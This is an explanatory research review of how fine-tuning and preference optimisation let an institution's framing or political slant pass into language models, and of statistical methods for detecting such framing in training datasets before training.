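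The food safety answers come closer to separating framing from facts. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 accurate answers in a scientific style, then had the same content rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. The rewritten answers divide food into "clean vs. contaminated" and "pure vs. compromised", and often mention the writer's personal habits. Both versions recommend keeping food below 40°F or above 140°F.

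On a scale from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous), the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on general health questions. The score fell slightly in the copy trained on the scientific answers and rose by 0.49 in the copy trained on the wellness answers. The wellness copy's scores also rose by 0.42 on weather lore and 0.35 on history and archaeology. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the misconception, but the wellness copy replied sympathetically and called the wish to take "decisive action" understandable.

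Two details weaken the comparison. First, the rewriting did not preserve every fact. In one example, the wellness version leaves out the scientific answer's warning that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator. Second, tone may have affected the judge's scores directly, since the wellness copy's score rose by 0.27 even on the questions about hobbies, which leave little room for credulity. Still, the change in how that copy handled the 5G question is hard to explain by tone alone.

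Experts usually write chatbot answers in an ordinary helpful tone, which could weaken the effect. To test this, the researchers rewrote the economics answers in the standard ChatGPT style, keeping the content and structure. According to the judge, this reduced the average shift by more than a third for the right-leaning copy and by about a sixth for the left-leaning copy. For the right-leaning copy, extreme answers to the eight open questions fell from 28% to 2%.

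The tests without a judge showed little or no weakening of the slant. When forced to choose between two options, the right-leaning copy trained in the assistant tone picked the left-wing one 27% of the time, compared with 23% after training on academic prose. For the left-leaning copies, the figures were 83% and 84%. The Pew survey questions showed no weakening. The assistant tone seems to make the slant less visible in a model's prose while leaving its choices much the same. If so, a developer who reads a sample of the model's answers could underestimate the slant.

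### Popular training sets carry stances too

Nobody designed WildChat or Alpaca, two popular public datasets for supervised fine-tuning, to influence a model's opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Researchers made Alpaca by having an earlier OpenAI model write tasks and answers, starting from 175 examples written by people.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on each dataset. During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about 11 disputed topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They took the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

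The same base model ended up with different stances depending on the dataset it was trained on. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. These changes matched the stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of WildChat's examples related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Later preference optimisation usually changed the model's stances little.

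The researchers sorted 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind many of the conversations. The other 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. OpenAI's decision about when its chatbot should decline to give an opinion had passed, through users' conversations, into models that OpenAI had nothing to do with. This closely resembles inherited framing, although the answers came from a machine and not from experts.

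Bhatia and colleagues connect Alpaca's support for immigration to a general tendency of machine-written answers to be agreeable, so it may not be a political view. The datasets also differ in their questions, and WildChat has more than five times as many training examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the answers alone. Still, the comparison shows that a model can pick up a stance from material collected for a different purpose.

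### Models trained on one organisation's material

Tests with a real source are rarer. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to take different political positions. He trained the left-wing version on publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and the right-wing version on *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. For the third, DepolarizingGPT, he used content from one think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics*. He also included answers that GPT-3.5 had written using principles from both sources.

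He then gave the models 11 political orientation tests. The left- and right-wing versions moved in the directions he intended, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre. That fits the think tank's aim of combining left and right, so a real organisation's outlook probably did affect the model. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the think tank, the book and the machine-written answers. Rozado also chose his material to make the model moderate.

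Rozado acknowledges that a model can score near the centre on these tests either because it holds moderate views or because its strong views on both sides cancel out. He thinks DepolarizingGPT is moderate. Even if he is right, a left–right score can't show whether the model has adopted the Institute's way of dividing up politics, which we would expect if it had inherited the Institute's framing. A model could describe every dispute in the Institute's categories and still score near the centre.

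In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) split official party manifestos from the 2019 Flemish election into passages and had Gemma-3 27B turn every commitment into a citizen's question and an answer in the party's favour. They trained a separate version of the same model on each party's answers, applied preference optimisation, and had three of the versions negotiate a coalition agreement. In the three simulations, 57% of the classified provisions kept a manifesto commitment, intact or weakened.

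Each model could also look up passages from its party's manifesto during the talks, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the models absorbed their source. A model with no special training might have done nearly as well given the same passages. The researchers leave that comparison to future work. They also chose the partisan framing deliberately, training the models to say "we will" instead of "the party proposes".

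The model trained on the largest party's manifesto also chaired the talks, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. This part of the set-up is closer to the problem of a supposedly neutral assistant. In early trials, an untrained chair had favoured moderate parties, even with figures for each party's bargaining power. The trained chair followed those figures more closely. The largest party ended up with 40% of the measurable influence over the agreement, less than its actual 50% share of the coalition's seats. Nobody tried a chair trained on a smaller party's manifesto, which would have shown whether the chair's own training tilted the result.

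Both projects had a language model rewrite or extend the source. *PoliTune*, by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, did the same with posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with American conservatives, and from left-leaning parts of Reddit. The posts were too messy to make good training answers, so Llama 3 wrote cleaner ones with the same political slant. Rewriting like this may sharpen a slant, because the model produces the consistency that researchers ask for. It may also remove subtler habits, such as the source's usual omissions.

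*Llama meets EU* (2024) avoided most of that rewriting. Its researchers trained several versions of a Llama chatbot, each on speeches by members of a single party in the European Parliament. They paired each speech with a standard question about the debate's topic and kept the politician's own words as the answer. They describe the results as "data-driven mirrors" of the parties' ideologies. But a politician's speech openly argues for one side, and few people would mistake it for reference material.

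Evidence from pretraining suggests that a dominant source can influence a model even if no one chose it. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of research on government-controlled news, reports that official publications underlie much of the Chinese-language text on the web and strongly influence what models write in Chinese. It adds that an effect does not require large volumes of state media. These findings apply only loosely to expert-written answers, because propaganda can be false as well as one-sided and developers use far more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

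### When the predicted shift doesn't appear

Terry (2026) tested even narrower training in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry trained two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one on 99 examples with teams from the American South and the other on 98 with teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and registered nine political questions in advance to test this.

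Both copies changed a great deal, and in much the same way. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, the highest possible, with near certainty. Each trained copy sometimes answered 1. Both copies supported the right to bear arms, a conservative position in the United States, more strongly than the original did, yet they also supported abortion. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy and asked only about guns, the result would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

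Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, since the original usually denied having any. The training may also have damaged them, because when Terry asked them to explain their ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, such as a line about anxiety and taco ingredients. A shift away from the original model is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed a point of view. Graham and colleagues have stronger evidence because their left- and right-leaning copies moved in opposite directions. Those copies, like almost all their models, also did as well as the original on a standard test of school mathematics.

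Anthropic's work on its Claude models also gives reasons to doubt that the effects of training always extend beyond cases like those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. But when the researchers trained directly on cases like those in the test, scores improved on that test and not on separate audits.

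Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with the finding that training on 50 workplace answers changed what GPT-4.1 writes about unrelated subjects. Both could be true, because Anthropic wants a particular good trait to appear reliably everywhere, while Graham and colleagues counted any average movement along a very broad scale. Training can shift a model's average outlook even if it is too unreliable to make the model trustworthy.

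### Inferring the author

Graham and colleagues suggest that training on answers about taxes could affect a model's answers about prisons because the model infers what kind of person would write the tax answers, then writes as that person on other subjects.

The idea starts from pretraining, where a model predicts text by many authors and does better if it infers who is likely to be writing. Authors who warn that capital taxes reduce revenue are also more likely than average to oppose environmental regulation, so the model learns to associate the two views. Fine-tuning on 200 economics answers could teach the model each answer separately, or it could make the model generally more inclined to write like a free-market economist. The second change would improve its predictions on all 200 answers at once, and it would also affect subjects the answers don't cover.

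A simplified calculation shows how a faint slant could add up. Suppose the model has to decide between two possible authors, A and B. After n answers, the odds in favour of A are

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where each r is the probability that A would write that answer divided by the probability that B would. If every answer is just 2% more likely to come from A, then r is 1.02, and 200 answers multiply the odds by 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. Fifty such answers multiply them by only 2.7. Real training doesn't calculate odds like this, and answers written from one source are not independent pieces of evidence. But the sum suggests why a reviewer who reads answers one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them while the whole set points clearly to one kind of author.

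Several results fit this explanation better than the idea that models just shift left or right. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment, as an elderly professor might. The right-leaning economics copy accepted racial theories when a question presented them academically, yet resisted conspiracy theories. The wellness answers also fit, since their tone reveals far more about the writer than their advice on refrigerators does. Terry describes a related experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it were living in that century.

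The explanation also helps explain some of the failures. An answer as short as "Clemson football" reveals very little about a person, so the sports copies may have had too little information to learn from. Advice about an ethical dilemma reveals much more of a character than a list of correct choices, which could be why Anthropic's advice training generalized further than training on the test cases. But these are guesses made after the fact, and a theory about authors could fit many results.

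Some evidence points to a cruder explanation based on associations between words. The right-leaning copies became more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road, and starboard over port. A conservative economist would have no reason to make those choices, but word associations would explain them and might also account for some of the political shift. In their conference poster, Graham and colleagues admit that they "don't really know the mechanism yet".

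Their method may also have made it unusually easy to infer an author. The language model that wrote the 200 economics answers had instructions to play a particular kind of economist, so all the answers came from one consistent character. A group of doctors working from one guideline would not share a single character. If the explanation is right, a model trained on their answers might infer something narrower than a political identity. For example, answers written from the College of Radiology's statement could teach it to write like a specialist who looks for cancer early. Testing for a shift would then mean checking its advice on screening for lung or prostate cancer, which none of these experiments examined.

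## Why do preference ratings leave a shared frame in place?

After supervised fine-tuning, experts often rate a chatbot's answers in pairs, choosing only between the answers they are shown. If both answers come from one source institution's materials, the rater can pick the clearer or more accurate one, but that choice gives developers no information about the frame the answers share, so it doesn't help them correct a slant.

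### How the frame cancels out

Most preference optimisation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, or reward, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

How often one answer wins against another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time.

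Suppose that an answer's reward depends on just two things:

r = 2 × accuracy + w × frame

Accuracy is 1 if the answer has no errors and 0 if it has any. Frame is 1 if the answer presents breast screening as the US Preventive Services Task Force does, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is how much raters value that presentation, and it is negative if they dislike it.

Now take two answers that doctors wrote from the Task Force's statement. Both present screening every two years as settled. Answer A gives the current starting age of 40, while answer B gives the old one of 50. The difference in reward is

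r(A) − r(B) = (2 + w) − (0 + w) = 2

The model predicts that A wins 88% of the time whether w is 5, 0 or −5. With a million more pairs like this, we could estimate very precisely how much raters value accuracy, but we still couldn't estimate w.

The missing weight matters when the chatbot could give a different kind of answer. Answer C is also accurate, but it explains that some bodies recommend yearly screening and that the choice depends on how a woman weighs false alarms against a small extra benefit. C has a reward of 2, and A has a reward of 2 + w. A should beat C 73% of the time if w is 1, but only 27% of the time if w is −1.

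Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general rule that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the question changes neither the predicted choices nor the ideal chatbot. The missing weight would therefore be harmless if every answer the chatbot could write carried the frame, but the chatbot can also write C, which does not.

In RLHF, developers reward the chatbot for high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the total to 1. Suppose that after SFT the chatbot gives answers like A nine times as often as answers like C, and that β is 1. A reward model with w = 0 leaves the ratio at 9 to 1, so the frame stays as strong as SFT made it. With w = 1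 the ratio rises to about 24 to 1, and with w = −1 it falls to about 3 to 1. All three reward models fit the experts' ratings equally well.

### What sets the weight instead

Developers usually build a real reward model from an existing language model, often the chatbot after SFT, and adjust it until it predicts the ratings. The reward model has no separate setting for a frame, and the starting model's leanings can survive where the ratings give no guidance.

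Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found good evidence that reward models keep biases from the language models they are built on. They asked ten leading reward models, each built from either Llama or Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer. The Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma ones to words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any training on ratings.

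The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same ratings and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

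These leanings came from pretraining, and the test used one-word answers, so the study doesn't show that a frame from expert-written answers would last as long. But such a frame could persist in the same way. If developers build the reward model from a chatbot that has already learned the Task Force's frame, the frame may affect both the answers and their scores. Few groups of specialists could produce 100,000 pairs to counteract it, and pairs that all share the frame wouldn't help.

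### What changes with direct preference optimisation

For a pair in which raters preferred A to B, direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to lower

−log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

where p is the probability that the chatbot now gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO. The chatbot's own probabilities play the part of the reward, and again only a difference counts. If both answers open with the same sentence about screening every two years, the terms for that sentence are identical and cancel exactly.

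The chatbot's tendency to write that sentence can still change, because DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without setting either probability. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one with 0.01. If training aims to make the preferred answer 20 times as likely as the other, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 would achieve that, and so would 0.004 and 0.0002. Both answers become more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, but the formula scores the two outcomes equally.

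Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained models on pairs of summaries and found that the probabilities of both summaries in a pair rose in some runs and fell in others. They explain that an adjustment that makes one answer more likely tends to make a similar answer more likely too, so the more words two answers share, the more their probabilities move together. Two answers from one guideline will often share many words.

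If both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability may go especially to answers that were already likely. After SFT on one institution's materials, many of those would probably carry the same frame. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no mechanism for making a good answer more likely if it never appears in the comparisons, which puts an answer like C at a disadvantage. A shared frame can therefore grow stronger or weaker during DPO, but only as a side effect, since the ratings don't favour either direction.

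### What a set of ratings can measure

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two answers in a pair, so that a label can provide evidence about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer the raters chose. The paper's example is an emphasis on secular or traditional values. If the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the dataset can't measure a preference between secular and traditional values, however strongly the raters feel. If some pairs differ and raters usually choose the secular answer, the dataset also expresses a preference for secular values.

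The source of a dataset's answers strongly affects what the dataset can measure. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose organisers gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models, and paired answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model to write several answers with "diverse values", and these differed much more in content.

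In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why 21 models gave less variety of this kind than one. They showed 15,000 people in five countries different answers to everyday questions and found that preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 models answered the same questions in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

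Zhang and colleagues then tested whether ratings could teach a model the neglected values. For each pair of answers to PRISM's questions, a GPT-4o judge picked the one closer to a chosen value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices using SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In comparisons with the original model on expressing the value, the trained models did little better than chance when the pairs came from ordinary sampling, but won around 70% to 90% of the time when the pairs came from the request for diverse values. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the exact figures depend on how it applies each value, but the comparison between the two kinds of pairs is still fair.

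Recruiting more varied raters would not solve this, because doctors who disagree about yearly screening can't express it by choosing between two answers that both recommend screening every two years.

Even a preference that raters do express can be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the raters described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability wasn't relevant to most of the questions. In HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. An answer like C, which describes a disagreement between institutions, might lose to a plain "every two years" for the same reason, even if the raters had no loyalty to the Task Force. This isn't inevitable, because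 Community Alignment showed no significant penalty for saying that the answer depends on a person's preferences and circumstances.

### When ratings did and didn't change a model's stance

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers some evidence that models learn mainly from the contrast within a pair. Across the 21 sets of pairs built for the study, a larger difference in quality between the two answers strongly predicted a larger improvement, up to a point. Quality is different from viewpoint, which the later experiments in *Value Drifts* address directly.

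Bhatia and colleagues took models that had been through SFT on WildChat or Alpaca and trained them further with one of three preference optimisation methods, DPO, PPO or SimPO. PPO is a common reinforcement learning method for RLHF. SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO that mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer has a large enough lead. The preference data came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular sets of ratings with about 61,000 pairs each. In most pairs, the two answers took very similar stances on the disputed topics and differed in things like length and tone.

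The researchers also made a synthetic set to see what would happen with a real contrast. For 9,453 questions, a Qwen model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. One version of the set always labelled the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always labelled the opposing answer as preferred. The table gives results for the small Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

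| Topic | Method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Synthetic labels for support: change in support | Synthetic labels for opposition: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
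| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

The DPO results fit the cancellation argument very well. DPO hardly changed the model's stance when the paired answers held similar views, but changed it greatly when they held opposite ones. On abortion, it could move a mostly neutral model to strong support or opposition, depending only on the preference labels.

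The results for the other methods are harder to explain. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes on ordinary ratings as minimal, but support for climate action rose by 0.27, which is more than minimal. PPO and SimPO moved the model further towards climate action with UltraFeedback than with labels that always rewarded support, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. This may be partly because UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs. The probability of a neutral answer also fell in all nine UltraFeedback results. The ratings may therefore have rewarded answers that engaged with the question, and the model may then have expressed a leaning it already had. If so, ratings could make an inherited frame more visible even if they don't assess the frame.

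The starting model mattered too. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that PPO left stances alone because it penalises moving away from the SFT model, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But with a model first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the labels favoured opposition. The paper reports identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this case, so they count as one result at most. SimPO moved the WildChat model towards support on all three topics but barely towards opposition. Developers trying to undo an inherited frame with contrasting pairs therefore can't assume that every method will work equally well in both directions.

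Raters' opinions might also pass into a model through preference pairs unrelated to them. A small, preliminary experiment trained separate copies of a very small model on PRISM ratings from four countries, using only neutral conversations. The copies differed slightly in style, but there was no reliable sign that any of them adopted its raters' national opinions. With only about 600 pairs per country, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

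### Grading by the source

Everything changes if one answer follows the source institution and the other doesn't. Suppose that experts compare A with C, and that their instructions tell them to check answers against the Task Force's statement. Both answers are accurate, so the difference in reward is now

r(A) − r(C) = (2 + w) − 2 = w

The frame no longer cancels, and the ratings directly measure its weight, w. If the experts choose A 95% of the time, the best estimate of w is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which is more than the weight of 2 on accuracy. The reward model would then score answer B, which has the wrong starting age but the Task Force's frame, at 2.9 and the accurate answer C at only 2.

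This result depends on the experts catching departures from the source more consistently than errors. In the example, they catch 95% of departures and 88% of errors. Careful experts might catch more errors, but a departure is often easier to spot. Anyone with the statement open can see that C doesn't just say "every two years", but they could easily miss a wrong figure for overdiagnosis.

Experts can reward a frame in this way without intending to. The ROSS lawyers may have done so when they gave top grades to passages that Westlaw had linked to its headnotes. A list of grading criteria taken from one guideline can have the same effect, because an answer will lose marks for leaving out whatever that guideline includes.

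Developers can also create the contrast by how they assemble pairs. Yuan and colleagues note that the preferred answers are sometimes the human-written ones from SFT. If the rejected answers are a model's own drafts, the expert's answer may be both more accurate and closer to the source. The difference in reward is then 2 + w, and we can infer only the total from the ratings. A total of 2.9 could mean that raters care only about accuracy, only about the frame, or about both. The model can learn to favour the source's frame in each case, because the frame predicts which answer wins.

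Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of grading by the source. A judge applied one fixed standard to every pair of answers, and the models learned that standard well once the answers differed on it. However, the judge was deliberately selecting for a value, while a doctor with a guideline is trying to select for correctness and will sometimes prefer a good answer that departs from the guideline. None of these experiments used experts who graded from a real institution's materials, so it is still unknown how strongly such ratings would teach a frame.

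## How can the framing be found in the dataset before training?

Before training, developers can look for inherited framing by comparing the training examples, the source institution's documents, and the court opinions or trial reports behind those documents. No single comparison is reliable, because each misses some frames and wrongly flags others.

### Recording where each example came from

The easiest check is to have experts record which document they used for each example, its date and the passage they relied on. These details take a few seconds to note at the time but are very hard to reconstruct later. In the ROSS case, Bibas relied partly on circumstantial evidence: LegalEase had access to Westlaw, and many memo questions looked more like a headnote than like the opinion the headnote summarised.

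The note should also say what the expert used the document for. The answers in the ROSS memos quoted court opinions, so a record of only the answers would have listed judges but no publisher. Experts should also name the institution behind each document, since a hospital leaflet that repeats the Task Force's advice isn't really a second source.

With such a record, developers can calculate how heavily a dataset depends on a few institutions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the institutions' shares of the examples, the effective number of institutions is

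1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Developers can estimate how many institutions a dataset effectively draws on by squaring each institution's share of the examples, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Four institutions with equal shares give 4. If one supplies 85% of the examples and three others supply 5% each, the result is about 1.4. Developers should calculate this separately for each subject, because a medical dataset could draw evenly on four institutions overall and still take everything about breast screening from one of them.

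Low source diversity only shows where to look for inherited framing, since one institution can dominate a dataset without slanting it. The record of sources is also incomplete, because a doctor who cites nothing may still be repeating a guideline learned years ago.

### Comparing the example with its source and with the raw material

An example can resemble the institution's text simply because both follow the same underlying material. To separate the two influences, a reviewer has to compare the example with both the institution's text and the underlying material.

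The ROSS court did this by hand for a batch of 2,830 headnotes. ROSS's expert witness, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, had reported that the memo questions for this batch closely resembled the headnotes, and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Bibas treated this as a concession but still "slogged through" the batch one headnote at a time. He counted 2,243 headnotes as copied because their wording closely matched the memo question but not the opinion.

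The 2,243 headnotes that Bibas found were copied make up 79% of the batch. The batch contained the most likely cases among the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of copying, so drafters did not necessarily copy 79% of their questions. Bibas also left every doubtful case for trial, so 2,243 is a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

A developer with thousands of examples can turn the same comparison into a score:

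score = similarity to the source's text − similarity to the raw material

One simple measure of similarity is the share of the example's words that also appear in the other text. In Bibas's imaginary example about originality in copyright, the question has 19 words. If "mean" and "means" count as the same word, 18 of the 19 appear in the headnote and 14 appear in the Supreme Court's sentence, so the score is 18/19 − 14/19, or about 0.21. Words the question could hardly avoid, like "copyright" and "creativity", appear in both texts and cancel out. The positive score comes from "originality", "for", "purposes" and "has", which are in the headnote but not in the Court's sentence.

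However, this version of the score cannot detect the missing "only", because it counts the words in the question and so leaves out any word that the headnote's editor dropped.

Matching single words causes other errors. Before his 2025 ruling, Bibas ordered ROSS to list the headnotes that quoted opinions word for word or nearly so. In its *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendant ROSS's List of Headnotes* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that ROSS had marked words as copied if they appeared anywhere in the opinion, in any order. In one headnote, "required" referred to what bribery laws require, while in the opinion it referred to what a jury had to do. A false match like this makes the headnote look closer to the opinion than it is, which hides the publisher's influence. Matching runs of several words would prevent many of these errors.

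The same filing, which is one side's argument, describes a case that the score should catch easily. West's editors began a headnote by explaining that the points that followed were for deciding whether to dismiss a case as a sanction. Their phrase wasn't in the opinion, but the memo question repeated it with only slight changes.

In medicine, the score can be high even when an answer hasn't inherited the institution's framing. Patient guides use plain language and trial reports use statistical language, so almost any answer written for patients will look more like the guide. Developers can test for this by asking a few experts to answer the same questions without the source. If their answers score just as high, the score reflects the subject or the style rather than the institution.

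The score fails completely when the institution quotes its raw material word for word. The example is then equally similar to both texts and scores zero, even though an editor chose which sentence to quote. In 2023 Bibas thought a headnote's originality depended on how much its text overlapped with the opinion. By 2025 he had changed his mind, and compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something new by choosing what to cut away from a block of marble.

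Thomson Reuters lists six choices its editors make: which opinions to annotate, how many headnotes to write, which concepts to include, which passages to link to them, how to word them and where to classify them. Comparing wording can detect only one of the six. To detect the choice of passages, a reviewer could check how often the examples use passages that the institution has highlighted. If headnotes link to 20% of an opinion's paragraphs but 90% of the memo passages come from those paragraphs, that would be suspicious. However, lawyers working without headnotes would also favour the important paragraphs, so the reviewer would again need those lawyers' answers for comparison.

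Comparing claims works better than comparing words when the source material is a clinical trial. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases from UK universities, the research papers behind them, and 668 news stories about them. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on newer material, looking at advice, causal claims, and conclusions about humans drawn from nonhuman research. They describe the earlier result as a strong association between exaggeration in the news and similar exaggeration in the press releases.

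A reviewer could check screening answers in the same way. For example, an answer that presents "every two years" as settled matches the Task Force's recommendation but goes beyond the evidence from the trials.

### Comparing word use with other institutions' answers

To judge emphasis, the developer can compare the dataset with answers that other experts have written from other institutions' materials. Raw material is no use for this, because a trial report doesn't show how often a doctor ought to mention overdiagnosis. The developer can count each word in both sets of answers and look for large differences, but the obvious ways of measuring a difference work badly.

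Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin' Words*, using speeches about abortion in the US Senate. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, very common words ranked highest, with "to" at the top for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. Ratios gave too much weight to rare words. The odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher for Republicans than for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and related words.

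Their solution is to measure the difference as a ratio, pull it towards zero when there is little data, and then divide it by its uncertainty. Suppose that a word appears y₁ times among n₁ words in the source set and y₂ times among n₂ words in the comparison set. The difference in log-odds is

δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Statisticians call the added counts α and α₀ a Dirichlet prior. They work as if the developer had added to each set an extra text of α₀ words, in which the word appears α times. A sensible α₀ text has the word at its usual rate in general writing on the subject. The uncertainty comes mostly from the word's own counts, so

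z ≈ δ / √[1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)]

With no real difference, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Suppose that "overdiagnosis" appears 6 times in 50,000 words of answers written from one institution's materials and 40 times in 50,000 words written from others'. These counts are invented. With a prior of 10 for the word and 10,000 in all, the calculation is

δ = log(16 / 59,984) − log(50 / 59,950) ≈ −1.14

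z ≈ −1.14 / √(1/16 + 1/50) ≈ −4.0

The word's odds of appearing in the source set are about a third of those in the comparison set, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table adds two more words with invented counts to show the effects of the prior and the z-score.

| Word | Source set | Comparison set | Prior for the word | δ without the prior | δ with the prior | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
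| overdiagnosis | 6 | 40 | 10 | −1.90 | −1.14 | −4.0 |
| lymphoedema | 0 | 2 | 1 | minus infinity | −1.10 | −1.0 |
| the | 2,600 | 2,500 | 500 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +1.3 |

Subtracting the counts would rank "the" first, with a difference of 100 uses. A ratio without the prior would rank "lymphoedema" first, based on two uses. Only "overdiagnosis" has a large z-score.

This prior assumes that "overdiagnosis" normally appears once per 1,000 words, which is more often than it appears in either set. Using the average rate of the two sets instead changes δ to −1.44 and z to −4.2. The conclusion holds here, but with smaller counts the choice of prior could change it.

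In the Senate speeches, the method found differences that look like frames. Republicans used words about the baby and the details of the procedure, while Democrats used words about women and their right to choose. Monroe and colleagues advise against the common practice of deleting frequent words first, because that would have removed "her". The same advice applies to screening answers, where the balance between "you" and "patients" may reveal the default viewpoint. A preference for "recall" over "false positive" would also merit a closer look.

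Some differences will arise by chance. In a test of 5,000 words, about 250 would pass the 1.96 mark this way, so developers need a stricter limit. They can also split the source set in half at random and compare the halves, which should reveal almost no differences. Monroe and colleagues did a similar check with speeches congratulating sports teams, where a related version of their method found only a handful of words with tiny party differences.

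The formula also counts each use of a word as separate evidence. If three long answers contain all 40 uses of "overdiagnosis", the evidence is much weaker than a z-score of −4.0 suggests. Counting the answers that contain the word, instead of its uses, gives a more accurate result.

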